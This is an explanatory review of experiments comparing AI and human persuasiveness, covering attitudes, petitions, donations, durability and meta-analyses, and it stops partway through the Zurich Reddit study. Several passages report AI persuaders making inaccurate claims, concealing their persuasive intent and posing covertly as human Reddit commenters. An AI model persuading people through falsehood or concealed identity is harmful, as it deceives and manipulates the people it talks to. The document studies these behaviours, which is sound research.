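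The Levers study assigned instructions to models at random, so it gives better evidence about claims than the 13 conditions in the 2026 contest. Instructions that produced more claims also persuaded more, with a correlation of 0.77, although the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 pp more persuasion. At that rate, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the constrained AI's persuasive effect in 2026 by 7.5 pp, but the reduction was 4.2 pp. This smaller reduction is consistent with diminishing returns, because the Levers rate comes from conversations that averaged fewer than six claims. Across all the variations in the Levers study, the number of claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasiveness. An instruction to use facts may also change a model's tone or how it organises its case, so this evidence isn't conclusive either.

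Personal information made little difference. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some cases also details such as age, education and party. This added 0.43 percentage points (0.22 to 0.64). That is some evidence against the idea that each person needs a particular argument to be persuaded, unless these were the wrong details for finding it.

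Further training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The technique that worked uses a second model, called a reward model, which the researchers trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At every turn the chatbot drafts at least 12 replies, and the software sends the one with the highest predicted score. This added 2.3 pp to the 7.3 pp effect of open models (those anyone can download and modify). In the preprint, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report that it raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, from about 6 to 9 pp, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Leading commercial models gained only 0.6 pp on average, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that choosing the best one made less difference.

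Model size mattered less. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 pp more persuasive, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The researchers believe the two versions were the same size, so they attribute the gap to OpenAI's changes in training. This weakens Linch's argument that AI persuasion has barely improved since 2024. If the GPT-4o in the 2026 contest was the March 2025 version, as Linch guesses, it was already substantially more persuasive than the August 2024 version.

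### More persuasion, less accuracy

Levers also checked whether the claims were true. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and any claim above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the share usually fell when persuasiveness rose. Instructions to use facts made the March 2025 version of GPT-4o more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were then accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The table shows the results of other changes.

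| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | +2.3 pp | −2.2 points |
| Training on about 9,000 successful conversations (open models) | +0.3 pp, not significant | +4.9 points |
| Moving from the August 2024 to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o | +3.5 pp | −12.5 points |
| Telling Llama 3.1-405B to make things up | −0.7 pp, not significant | −2.5 points |

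The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations they expected to be the most persuasive, given the model, instructions, training and personal information. In these conversations, the average effect was 15.9 pp overall and 26.1 pp among people who had started out opposed. The average effect for all conversations was 9.4 pp. But 30% of the claims in the selected conversations were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

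Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive, so the evidence doesn't show that lying works. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives one possible explanation for the inaccuracy, which is that a model making many claims runs out of reliable facts and falls back on weaker material. Telling the model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, which seems to support this explanation, but the test was weak because the instruction lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points.

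A model can be more persuasive without being less accurate. When the researchers trained open models of different sizes in the same way, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. In the 2026 contest, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate.

Within a single conversation, inaccurate claims seem to persuade about as well as accurate ones. In the 2026 contest, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims (an R-squared of 0.75 instead of 0.89), but with only 13 conditions, one or two unusual models could produce that gap. The persuadees' reactions are stronger evidence. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from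 inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

### Did confidence matter?

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They studied a quiz in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had beaten paid humans at steering people's answers, looking for features of writing that Claude used more than humans did and that were also associated with greater success. Words of extreme conviction, such as "completely" and "totally", fit both criteria. They estimate that these words accounted for about 1.5 of the roughly 8 percentage points by which Claude led.

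Claude also wrote more than the humans, about 70 words per question to their 14. In the same analysis, the researchers estimated that the extra words accounted for 6.5 points of Claude's lead. The interval runs from just below zero to 12.2, so length could explain all of the lead or none of it. Liu and colleagues also warn that the apparent effect of words of conviction may come from something else about the AI's writing that they didn't measure. The Chinese model DeepSeek v3 used such words more often than Claude did but was less persuasive.

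In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues checked for the same pattern and didn't find it. Their AI used fewer words of conviction than the human persuaders, and adjusting for this did not reduce its lead. The difference may come from the task. Someone choosing between two quiz answers mostly has to decide whether their partner knows the right one, and confidence is a natural clue. In a dispute about pensions or immigration, a persuader can offer far more facts and reasons.

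An advantage that comes from long messages depends on people reading them. Where people skim, or where the medium keeps messages short, the constrained AI's draw with the coached debaters is the better guide to what would happen.

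## Does a changed opinion lead to action, and does it last?

In the policy experiments, the people being persuaded only had to move a slider. Campaigns and charities need people to vote, sign or donate, sometimes weeks after the conversation. Linch's broad definition of persuasion also includes action. David Rand, a Cornell University professor and senior researcher on several experiments with voters, warns in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that voting intentions are not the same as votes.

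### Signing petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on whether chatbots could get people to act. The experiments ran in September 2025 and March 2026 with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part more than once. Each participant received one of eight real petitions at random, on causes such as protecting trees, preventing nuclear war and opposing facial recognition. Most participants then talked to an AI instructed to get their signature without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. About a fifth had a control conversation on a neutral topic such as recycling. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

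Signing took some effort. Participants who were willing to sign went to a separate web page, typed their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and clicked a button. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Unlike points on the attitude scale, these are percentages of people, so for every hundred who talked to a persuasive AI, about 13 to 20 more signed than in the control group.

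The first experiment also measured three other actions:

- **Giving.** Participants received a bonus of 50p, £1, £2 or £4 and could give any part of it to the organisation. Those who had talked to a persuasive AI gave 8p more on average, or 4.9 pp of the bonus.
- **Not switching.** At the end, participants could redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. The persuasive AI made them 11.3 pp more likely to leave it with the original organisation.
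- **Working.** Participants could click up to 100 times to raise 3p a click, and those who had talked to a persuasive AI clicked 2.3 more times. This is the weakest result, because it is no longer statistically significant without the petition on child poverty.

The study had no human persuaders. The researchers compared their results with earlier randomised experiments on petitions, including some that used face-to-face canvassing or direct messages, and found that AI's effects were similar or larger. But those experiments varied widely in their causes, audiences and methods, so the comparison cannot show whether AI persuades better than a professional doing the same job.

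### Why changing minds and getting signatures differ

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the AIs that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures. Their first experiment compared 15 conditions, each combining one of five models with one of three types of instruction. The correlation between a condition's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Neither figure differs reliably from zero.

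This result compares kinds of AI, not individual people, so it doesn't show that people sign petitions regardless of what they think, or that someone whose mind has changed is no more likely to act. It is also imprecise. A rough calculation from the number of conditions gives an interval of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first correlation and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so there could still be a fairly strong relationship. The strategies also had quite similar effects on signing, which left little variation for attitudes to predict.

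The results for individual strategies are more informative, because the researchers assigned them at random. One strategy was to give people facts and evidence about the issue, as the AI did in the contest against the debaters. In the first experiment, this raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mix of other instructions. But the effects on signing were almost the same, at about 12 and 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, giving facts was again among the best ways to change attitudes, but it increased signatures the least of all eight strategies, by 16.2 percentage points.

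The most effective strategy for signatures, at 23.7 pp, was to describe all the others to the model and let it choose among them. Asking people to plan exactly when and how they would act came second (21.2 pp), followed by leading them from small commitments to larger ones (20.6 pp). All eight strategies worked, and the best beat the worst by only 7.5 pp. The differences were proportionally much larger for attitudes, where the best strategy had more than ten times the effect of the worst.

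Participants' reports of how much they learned show a similar contrast. Attitudes changed more in conditions where participants felt they had learned more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between reported learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16, which is no evidence of a relationship.

A likely explanation is that the two effects occurred mostly in different people. The AI changed attitudes mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did. Someone who already opposes facial recognition needs little persuading but may never have signed a petition, and a short conversation followed by a link can be enough to get them to sign. Political scientists call this mobilisation. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is less reliable than the preregistered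 findings, but they checked that the pattern did not arise simply because supporters had no room left to move up the attitude scale.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on experiments before elections, reports that chatbots did more to win over a candidate's opponents than to mobilise supporters. The researchers measured this on a scale of stated preferences, where supporters have less room to change. The result therefore agrees with the petition study on attitudes, but it cannot show who would have voted.

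This makes it risky to predict behaviour from the contest with the debaters. AI won largely by supplying more facts, and facts about the issue were the least effective way to get signatures. An AI could easily be better than a professional at winning an argument without being better at getting someone to act.

### Claude against a charity's former fundraisers

Study 4 of the 2026 contest tested this directly. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, the firm that had supplied the canvassers for Study 3, and chose a cause the firm knew well. Its team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Pay and prizes were the same as in Study 3.

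The canvassers faced only Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier studies. The researchers told it to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. This strategy had worked in the petition study, but a mixed strategy had produced the most signatures, so the model's instructions may not have been the best available.

Each of the 2,888 persuadees had one text conversation, either with Claude, with a canvasser, or with an AI on a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of ten minutes. Afterwards, persuadees could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children and keep the rest. The researchers measured the percentage of the bonus each person gave, so an effect of 1 percentage point means one extra penny per person.

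AI raised giving by 21.3 pp over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pp. AI's lead was 14.7 pp, or about 15 pence per person. These figures come from the November version of the paper. The lead was smaller in the June version, the only one available when Linch wrote.

| | June version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on giving | 17.2 pp (11.3 to 23.1) | 21.3 pp |
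| Canvassers' effect on giving | 6.4 pp (0.0 to 12.8) | 6.6 pp |
| AI's lead | 10.8 pp (6.4 to 15.1) | 14.7 pp |
| AI's effect divided by the canvassers' | 2.7 | 3.2 |

This is why the June version described AI as "nearly 3x" more effective and the November version as "more than 3x". Both versions report the same total number of conversations and persuadees across the four studies, so the larger lead must come from how the researchers processed or analysed the data. AI's effect rose by 4.1 pp, while the canvassers' rose by only 0.2 pp. AI was clearly more effective in both versions, but the size of its lead evidently depends on analytical choices.

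The ratio is also easy to misread, because it compares only what each persuader added to giving in the control group. If people in the control group gave 40p on average, the November effects would mean about 61p after talking to AI and 47p after talking to a canvasser. AI would then raise about 30% more money in total, not three times as much. The ratio is also imprecise, which is another reason to prefer the lead in pence. In the June analysis, the interval for the canvassers' effect starts at zero, and dividing by a number that may be close to zero can give a very wide range of answers.

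AI persuaded more people to give and also drew larger gifts. In the June analysis, the share of people who gave anything was 6.0 pp higher with AI than with the canvassers (2.6 to 9.5), and the average gift among those who gave was 12.9 pp of the bonus higher (10.0 to 15.8), or about 13p. Even if every additional donor had given the full pound, they would have added only 6p per person, so a good part of AI's 10.8p lead must come from larger gifts. The comparison of gift sizes is less secure than the overall result because, although random assignment makes the full groups comparable, the people who chose to give after talking to AI may differ from those who chose to give after talking to a canvasser.

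Persuadees also answered 14 questions about seven ways a conversation might have moved them to give, and rated AI higher on all 14. The widest gaps were for planning how to give (15.0 points) and for being led towards a commitment (12.6), although Claude had not been instructed to use either technique. The two corresponding strategies had also done well in the petition study. But AI's advantage on every question may partly reflect a general good impression, since people who enjoyed the conversation or had already decided to donate could well have rated everything about it more highly.

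### Would AI also win larger donations?

Linch accepts that AI beat the canvassers but thinks the paper substantially overstates what this means. The canvassers asked for fractions of a pound, and Linch doubts that results at this scale generalise to real giving decisions.

Giving away part of an unexpected bonus is a different decision from entering bank details on a doorstep. In AppcoUK's earlier work for Save the Children, donors gave about £36.50 each on average, while persuadees in Study 4 could give at most £1. That pound came from a bonus they had only just received, worth about five minutes of their pay.

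The £1 limit may also have hidden the canvassers' main strength, because fundraising income can depend on a few people who give a lot. If a canvasser persuaded one person in fifty to give £36.50 and the rest gave nothing, the average would be 73p for every person approached. In Study 4, that one donor could have given at most £1. The limit therefore favours persuaders who get small sums from many people, and AI may be particularly good at that.

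The experiment also has important strengths. The persuadees gave up real money, unlike participants in most earlier experiments on AI persuasion. The canvassers worked for a charity their firm had represented for years, so unfamiliarity with the cause can't explain their results, as it could in Study 3. Software assigned the persuadees at random, and only 3.5% dropped out before deciding about the donation, at similar rates in all groups. The £1 limit applied to both sides, so it can explain the small amounts but not, by itself, why AI got more.

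The petition study gives a little evidence on larger sums. Participants with bonuses of £2 or £4 gave 12p more after a persuasive conversation, compared with 8p more across all four bonus sizes. If the £2 and £4 bonuses were equally common, 12p is about 4% of their average, close to the 4.9 pp effect overall. The effect therefore seems to have grown roughly in proportion to the bonus. But £4 is still a small sum, and the AI was asking for signatures, not donations. That may also be why it raised giving so much less than Claude did in Study 4, where Claude asked for money.

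Linch is right that Study 4 cannot establish who would raise more in ordinary fundraising, but it does weaken any claim that AI's advantage is limited to changing what people say they think. Nobody has run the same contest with donations of £20 or £50 from people's own accounts, or with monthly gifts. Nor has anyone compared an AI using text with canvassers talking to people face to face. Neither Linch nor Hackenburg and colleagues have data on whether AI's lead survives at higher stakes, and Hackenburg and colleagues list large and recurring donations among the decisions for which AI's persuasiveness might differ. Tadepalli also accepts the donation result, but is much more sceptical than Hackenburg and colleagues that success in studies carries over to the outside world.

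### What remained months later

Linch also complained that earlier studies had mostly measured stated beliefs rather than behaviour or what people want in the long run. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted persuadees to see whether the effects had lasted. The results appeared in the November version, five weeks after Linch's article.

Most of the attitude change had faded a median of ten months after the policy conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About 15% of AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans', and AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 to 1.5 points.

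AI had a small effect and humans had no detectable effect, but the difference between the two may still be due to chance. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, and people who answer a survey ten months later may differ from those who ignore it.

The follow-up provides some evidence that people took in what the AI wrote. If AI had won merely by overwhelming them with long, fast replies, one might expect them to return to their old views faster than people who had talked to a human. Instead, at least as large a share of the initial effect lasted for AI as for human persuaders.

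Much of the fading probably happens early. According to Rand, quoted by Vanguard, about half of the effect remained after one month in British experiments and a third in American ones. If AI's 12.9 pp effect had halved every month, only about a hundredth of a point would have remained after ten months. Instead, 1.9 pp remained, which suggests that the fading slows and a small part of the change lasts much longer, although these figures come from different studies with different people and issues.

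The follow-up supports the view in Linch's analysis that laboratory results overstate what AI persuasion achieves in the world, since a 13-point effect from a single conversation can almost disappear within ten months. But it does not support ranking AI below skilled human persuaders, because the humans' effects faded at least as much.

How much the fading matters depends on when the persuader needs a result. If a campaign reaches voters the week before polling day, their new opinion has to last only a few days. A campaign that starts a year earlier would have to keep talking to them. Repeated conversations might make the change last longer, but the follow-up measured how much of the effect of short, separate conversations remained, so it can't show what regular contact would do.

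The researchers also gave people from Study 4 a new decision about donating, about four and a half months after the original conversation. They detected no effect of having talked to AI or to a canvasser, but they could have missed a modest one, because the canvassers' effect was barely detectable even on the day. For charities that hope for regular donors, the result offers no evidence that one good conversation makes someone more generous the next time. The money from the first decision had already gone to Save the Children.

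## Do other experiments agree?

One team ran all the contests with debaters and canvassers. Other researchers have compared AI with human persuaders for several years, and their results range from no advantage for AI to a clear one. The model's age and what the humans had to do explain most of the disagreement.

### Early models draw level

Experiments with models from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. In the earliest comparisons, people read one short message and then gave their opinion. Liu and colleagues review research by Bai and colleagues, which found that messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could change attitudes on policies such as gun control about as much as messages by ordinary people. In 2024 Durmus and colleagues, at Anthropic, found that each new generation of models wrote more persuasive arguments than the last, and that Claude 3 nearly matched human writers.

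In the same year, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 discuss conspiracy theories with people who believed in them. Their belief fell by about 20% and was still that much lower two months later. The experiment had no human persuaders, so a patient and well-informed person might have done just as well, although people often cite it as proof of AI's persuasive power.

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with professionals, using data from late 2023. Eight political consultants wrote 18 messages of under 200 words, arguing for and against three claims: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportation is a good solution to illegal immigration. GPT-4 wrote messages on the same positions. The researchers randomly assigned 4,955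 Americans to read messages by one kind of author, or no messages, before giving their views.

GPT-4's messages moved readers 3.0 pp further than the consultants' when arguing for the claims, and 2.4 pp further when arguing against them. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison. They mainly tested whether GPT-4 would persuade better if it wrote in the style of a Democrat or a Republican, and overall it didn't.

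GPT-4's lead came from right-leaning messages. On left-leaning messages, GPT-4 and the consultants did about equally well. All eight consultants were Democrats, and they may have been worse at arguing for things they didn't believe. They don't seem to have made less effort, since their right-leaning messages were as long as their left-leaning ones. Consultants also often work in teams over weeks, and they may seldom write messages of eight to twelve sentences.

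This study may also help explain why AI won in 2026. The researchers told GPT-4 to write roughly 187 words, the consultants' average, so it could not win by writing more. When the consultants argued for their own side, the result was a draw, as it was between the coached debaters and the constrained AI.

### Does AI need to know its audience?

Salvi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 debate people live and found that it beat human opponents only when it had personal data about the person it was debating. This suggested that AI's strength lay in tailoring its arguments.

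Most other evidence, however, suggests that tailoring messages to individual readers adds little or nothing to their persuasiveness. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 used readers' personal data to write messages for them individually, and these persuaded no better than generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear gain from tailoring, and the Levers study found only a very small one.

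Salvi's result may also be less distinctive than it looks. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) lists only 300 participants for each of the two comparisons, with and without personal data. With samples of that size, one lead can be statistically significant while another is not, even if the two are similar.

Argyle and colleagues also found that an interactive conversation was not clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. This counts somewhat against the idea that AI persuades better because it can converse, although they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o and compared AI with AI. If a single message persuades nearly as well, the length of the AI's replies may matter more than the back-and-forth.

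### Why the average is close to zero

Hölbling and colleagues searched for experiments that directly compared language models with human persuaders, and combined the results of the seven that met their criteria in a meta-analysis. The seven experiments included 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. On average, language models and humans did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. The estimated difference was 0.02 in AI's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

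These figures are Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. If opinions on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the estimate of 0.02 is half a point, and the interval runs from about −1 to 2 points. AI's 8.2 pp lead over random laypeople in the 2026 contest would then be about 0.33, far outside the interval.

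The two results are compatible because they concern different models. Hölbling and colleagues ended their search on 22 May 2025. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, four used GPT-4, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In seven comparisons, people read a single message. The human side included ordinary people writing about policy, a public health authority's vaccination messages and paid persuaders in a quiz, but no professional in a live conversation.

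The AI models being tested kept changing, so averaging the results works less well here than in medicine, where every trial can test the same drug. Suppose ten comparisons with old models each put AI 2 points behind people, and two comparisons with new models each put it 10 points ahead. The average is zero, which is wrong for every model in the set. An average like this mostly reflects which models researchers happened to study, and it is a poor guide to models that came out later.

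Hölbling and colleagues emphasize the variation between the 12 results more than the average. They estimate that about 76% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies and the rest is chance. When they added the studies in chronological order, AI was slightly behind at first, and the later studies brought the average up to about zero.

They also tried to find out what caused the variation. The model, format and topic made no significant difference individually, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. In the combined analysis, AI did much better in conversations than in single messages. But that analysis estimates six numbers from 12 data points, and the researchers warn that it may fit noise. It also ranks GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

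These factors are difficult to separate because every comparison with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used single messages, and every comparison with Claude used conversations. Only GPT-4 was tested in both formats, but its single messages were about health and its conversations were about politics. Some of the apparent benefit of conversation could therefore come from the difference in topic.

*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a much larger meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which covers 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. The meta-analysis also found no overall difference between AI and humans in changing attitudes or behaviour. AI changed behaviour more than humans did in one-way communication, such as newscasts, but not in live chats. Hölbling and colleagues found the opposite, which is another reason not to rely on either pattern.

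### Paid persuaders in a quiz

One of the seven studies in the meta-analysis gave its human persuaders a financial incentive. Schoenegger and colleagues called the first version *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. The revised version, by Liu and colleagues, adds a second experiment and has a more cautious title that begins with "When".

In the original experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct ones. A fifth worked alone. The others chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 human persuaders. The human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker gave the answer they argued for. For each question, software randomly assigned the persuader, human or AI, to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

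Quiz takers gave the answer their persuader argued for in 67.5% of cases with Claude and 59.9% with human persuaders. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, which provides a baseline for measuring how much each persuader changed people's answers.

| | Share of correct answers | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Human arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
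| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

The humans were between half and two thirds as persuasive as Claude, much like the debaters and canvassers in 2026. But these humans were ordinary Prolific participants whom the researchers had randomly chosen to be persuaders.

The second experiment tested DeepSeek v3 and found weaker results. DeepSeek beat humans only when it argued for wrong answers, by 34.7% to 28.2%. It had no significant lead overall or when it argued for right answers, perhaps partly because people already followed truthful human persuaders about 90% of the time, which left little room for improvement. The experiment also had no human persuaders of its own, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first experiment on the two types of question that both had used. Participants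 were therefore not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human persuader.

The revised version also reports that AI's lead shrank as the quiz went on. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the humans and lost about 1 point per question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. DeepSeek began about 7 points ahead and lost 0.8 points per question, so its lead would be almost gone by then. Human persuaders stayed equally effective throughout.

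People seem to have learned to distrust an AI that misled them. Claude's success declined significantly only when it argued for wrong answers. When a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, later compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people got tired of the AIs' repetitive phrasing.

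The 2026 contest could easily have missed this decline, because its persuadees had only one short conversation with an AI about a policy, where a weak claim is harder to recognise than a wrong quiz answer. The decline might also matter in the long relationships that Linch counts as persuasion, but ten questions in one sitting are a poor model of those, and an AI that argued honestly might not lose trust at all.

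### AI against political advertising

Two large studies compared AI with campaign advertising. The first, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), covered the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, talked for about eight minutes with an AI that argued for one of the candidates, and then rated their preference again.

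An AI supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, according to Polskie Radio. In Canada and Poland the shifts averaged about ten points, as Smithsonian Magazine reported in *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Replying to referees in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the researchers suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that new facts had less effect. They also report that an AI with little scope to personalise its arguments persuaded Polish voters about as well as the standard version.

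Some people changed their stated vote as well as their rating. Rand told Vanguard that about one in 25 did so in the US and about one in ten in Canada and Poland. The net gain for a candidate could be smaller. In the US, the share of people intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after talking with a pro-Harris AI, and Trump's share rose by 1.4 points after talking with a pro-Trump AI. In Canada, Mark Carney gained 5.0 points and Pierre Poilievre gained 7.2.

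The evidence that a third of the US effect lasted more than a month is weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't come from comparing randomly assigned groups. Lin and colleagues used each person's change right after the conversation to predict their change later. Someone who had moved ten points was, on average, still about 3.4 points from their starting position. When the researchers compared the groups, about 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, and it no longer differed significantly from zero. By then they had fewer people and a smaller effect to detect, so the effect may well have lasted, but the study can't establish that it did.

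The US shifts were about four times as large as those earlier experiments found for video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. This ratio is only a rough guide, because nobody in the *Nature* study was randomly assigned to watch an advertisement, and the earlier experiments used different people, at different times and with different candidates.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025 they randomly assigned some of their 12,988 participants to talk to an AI, watch a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate, or watch something unrelated to politics. The issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition, the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. The AIs raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, and the video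 by 13.5.

On the other issue, raising the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The researchers therefore used a result from their earlier study, in which an advertisement had reduced support by 9.7 percentage points. They adjusted this to 5.9 to allow for differences between the two groups of participants. The AIs' effect was 13.6 points, so AI led by 7.7 points with the adjustment and 3.9 without it.

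All four models in this experiment outperformed the advertising on both issues. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive and Grok 4 was generally among the weakest. In an earlier study, the same team found no significant difference between an older Claude model and advertisements. This improvement is further evidence against Linch's view that little has changed since 2024.

Chen and colleagues also attribute the increase to recent gains in general ability, but their own results give reason to doubt this. Grok 4 persuaded less well than the Claude model, even though it had scored strikingly well on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Differences in how companies train their models to converse may matter at least as much as general ability.

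They also tried the Levers study's exact instruction to use facts and evidence, and on average it made no difference. It helped Claude slightly but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. If the benefit varies this much between models, we can be less certain that the same strategy gave AI an advantage over the debaters in 2026.

The study's total of 19,145 participants and seven models includes a second experiment, from November 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. That experiment had no advertising group, so three of the seven models were never compared with a human-made message.

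Beating an advertisement is also much easier than beating the people who make it. The median conversation in the first experiment had seven turns and included 614 words from the AI. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a 30- to 60-second video fits only 75 to 150 words, and viewers can't ask it questions. A canvasser who talked to the same person for as long as the AI did would be a much harder test.

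### How much evidence involves skilled people?

The studies that seem to agree with the 2026 contest mostly set AI against something other than a professional in conversation.

| Study | What AI competed with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (data from 2023) | Single messages by political consultants | AI ahead on right-leaning messages, level on left-leaning ones |
| Liu and colleagues | Live chats with paid but untrained people | Claude ahead, DeepSeek ahead only when misleading people |
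| Lin and colleagues | Video advertisements in earlier experiments | AI's US effect about four times as large |
| Chen and colleagues | Short advocacy videos | AI ahead on both issues |
| The 2026 contest | Live chats with elite debaters and professional canvassers | AI ahead, but level with coached debaters at human length and speed |

Only the first and last rows compare the AI with skilled people who were trying to succeed at the same task. Kobi Hackenburg was a lead researcher on both. He also led the Levers study, from which the 2026 contest took its main strategy. If the team's methods share a weakness, such as a chat format that suits AI, its studies could agree with one another and still be misleading.

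Chen and colleagues at Yale also found AI ahead, using different software, different issues and American participants, so AI's persuasiveness is unlikely to be an accident of one team's methods. But neither their study nor the quiz tests the claim about professionals. Some live comparisons have even found AI and ordinary people equally persuasive. Liu and colleagues cite one by Havin and colleagues (2025), in which participants discussed controversial topics in Hebrew with AI or human partners.

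The finding that AI persuades better than skilled people is recent and comes mainly from live text conversations, in which the AI can write far more than its opponent. In the 2023 data, AI led only where Democratic consultants argued for right-leaning positions. A second team testing AI against its own professionals could add more to this evidence than another large experiment with advertisements.

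## What happened when people did not know they were talking to an AI?

Everyone in the experiments described so far knew they were taking part in a study. Linch argues that such experiments understate how persuasive AI can be. The main example compares two results from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. In OpenAI's test, raters put GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI comments on the forum itself, the AI reached about the 98th percentile. Linch notes that this is more than a standard deviation higher, and finds it even more striking how easily the models lied.

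Linch also says the field appears to agree that AI performs strongly and that its full performance is hard to elicit, citing Yang and colleagues (2026), who call AI's persuasiveness "already well-documented". But a researcher could agree that AI is persuasive and still doubt that experiments understate it, so the claim that they do depends heavily on the Reddit comparison.

### The Zurich experiment

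On r/ChangeMyView, posters award a "delta" to commenters who lead them to reconsider or modify their view. A delta requires much less than a complete reversal, and posters may give one for a consideration they had overlooked. But researchers did not recruit or pay these posters, which makes the Zurich study one of the few pieces of field evidence on AI persuasion.

The study's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, covers the four months from November 2024 to March 2025, when the researchers' accounts commented on 1,061 posts. Software randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. Models then wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content, and the software waited at least ten minutes before posting to make the account seem human.

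| Condition | What the AI had to work with | Comments that won a delta | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post, plus a guess at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% (13 to 25) | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | The post alone | 17% (12 to 23) | 98th | 96th |
| Community-aligned | Extra training on comments that had won deltas | 9% (5 to 14) | 88th | 75th |
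| Human commenters | – | 3% (2 to 3) | – | – |

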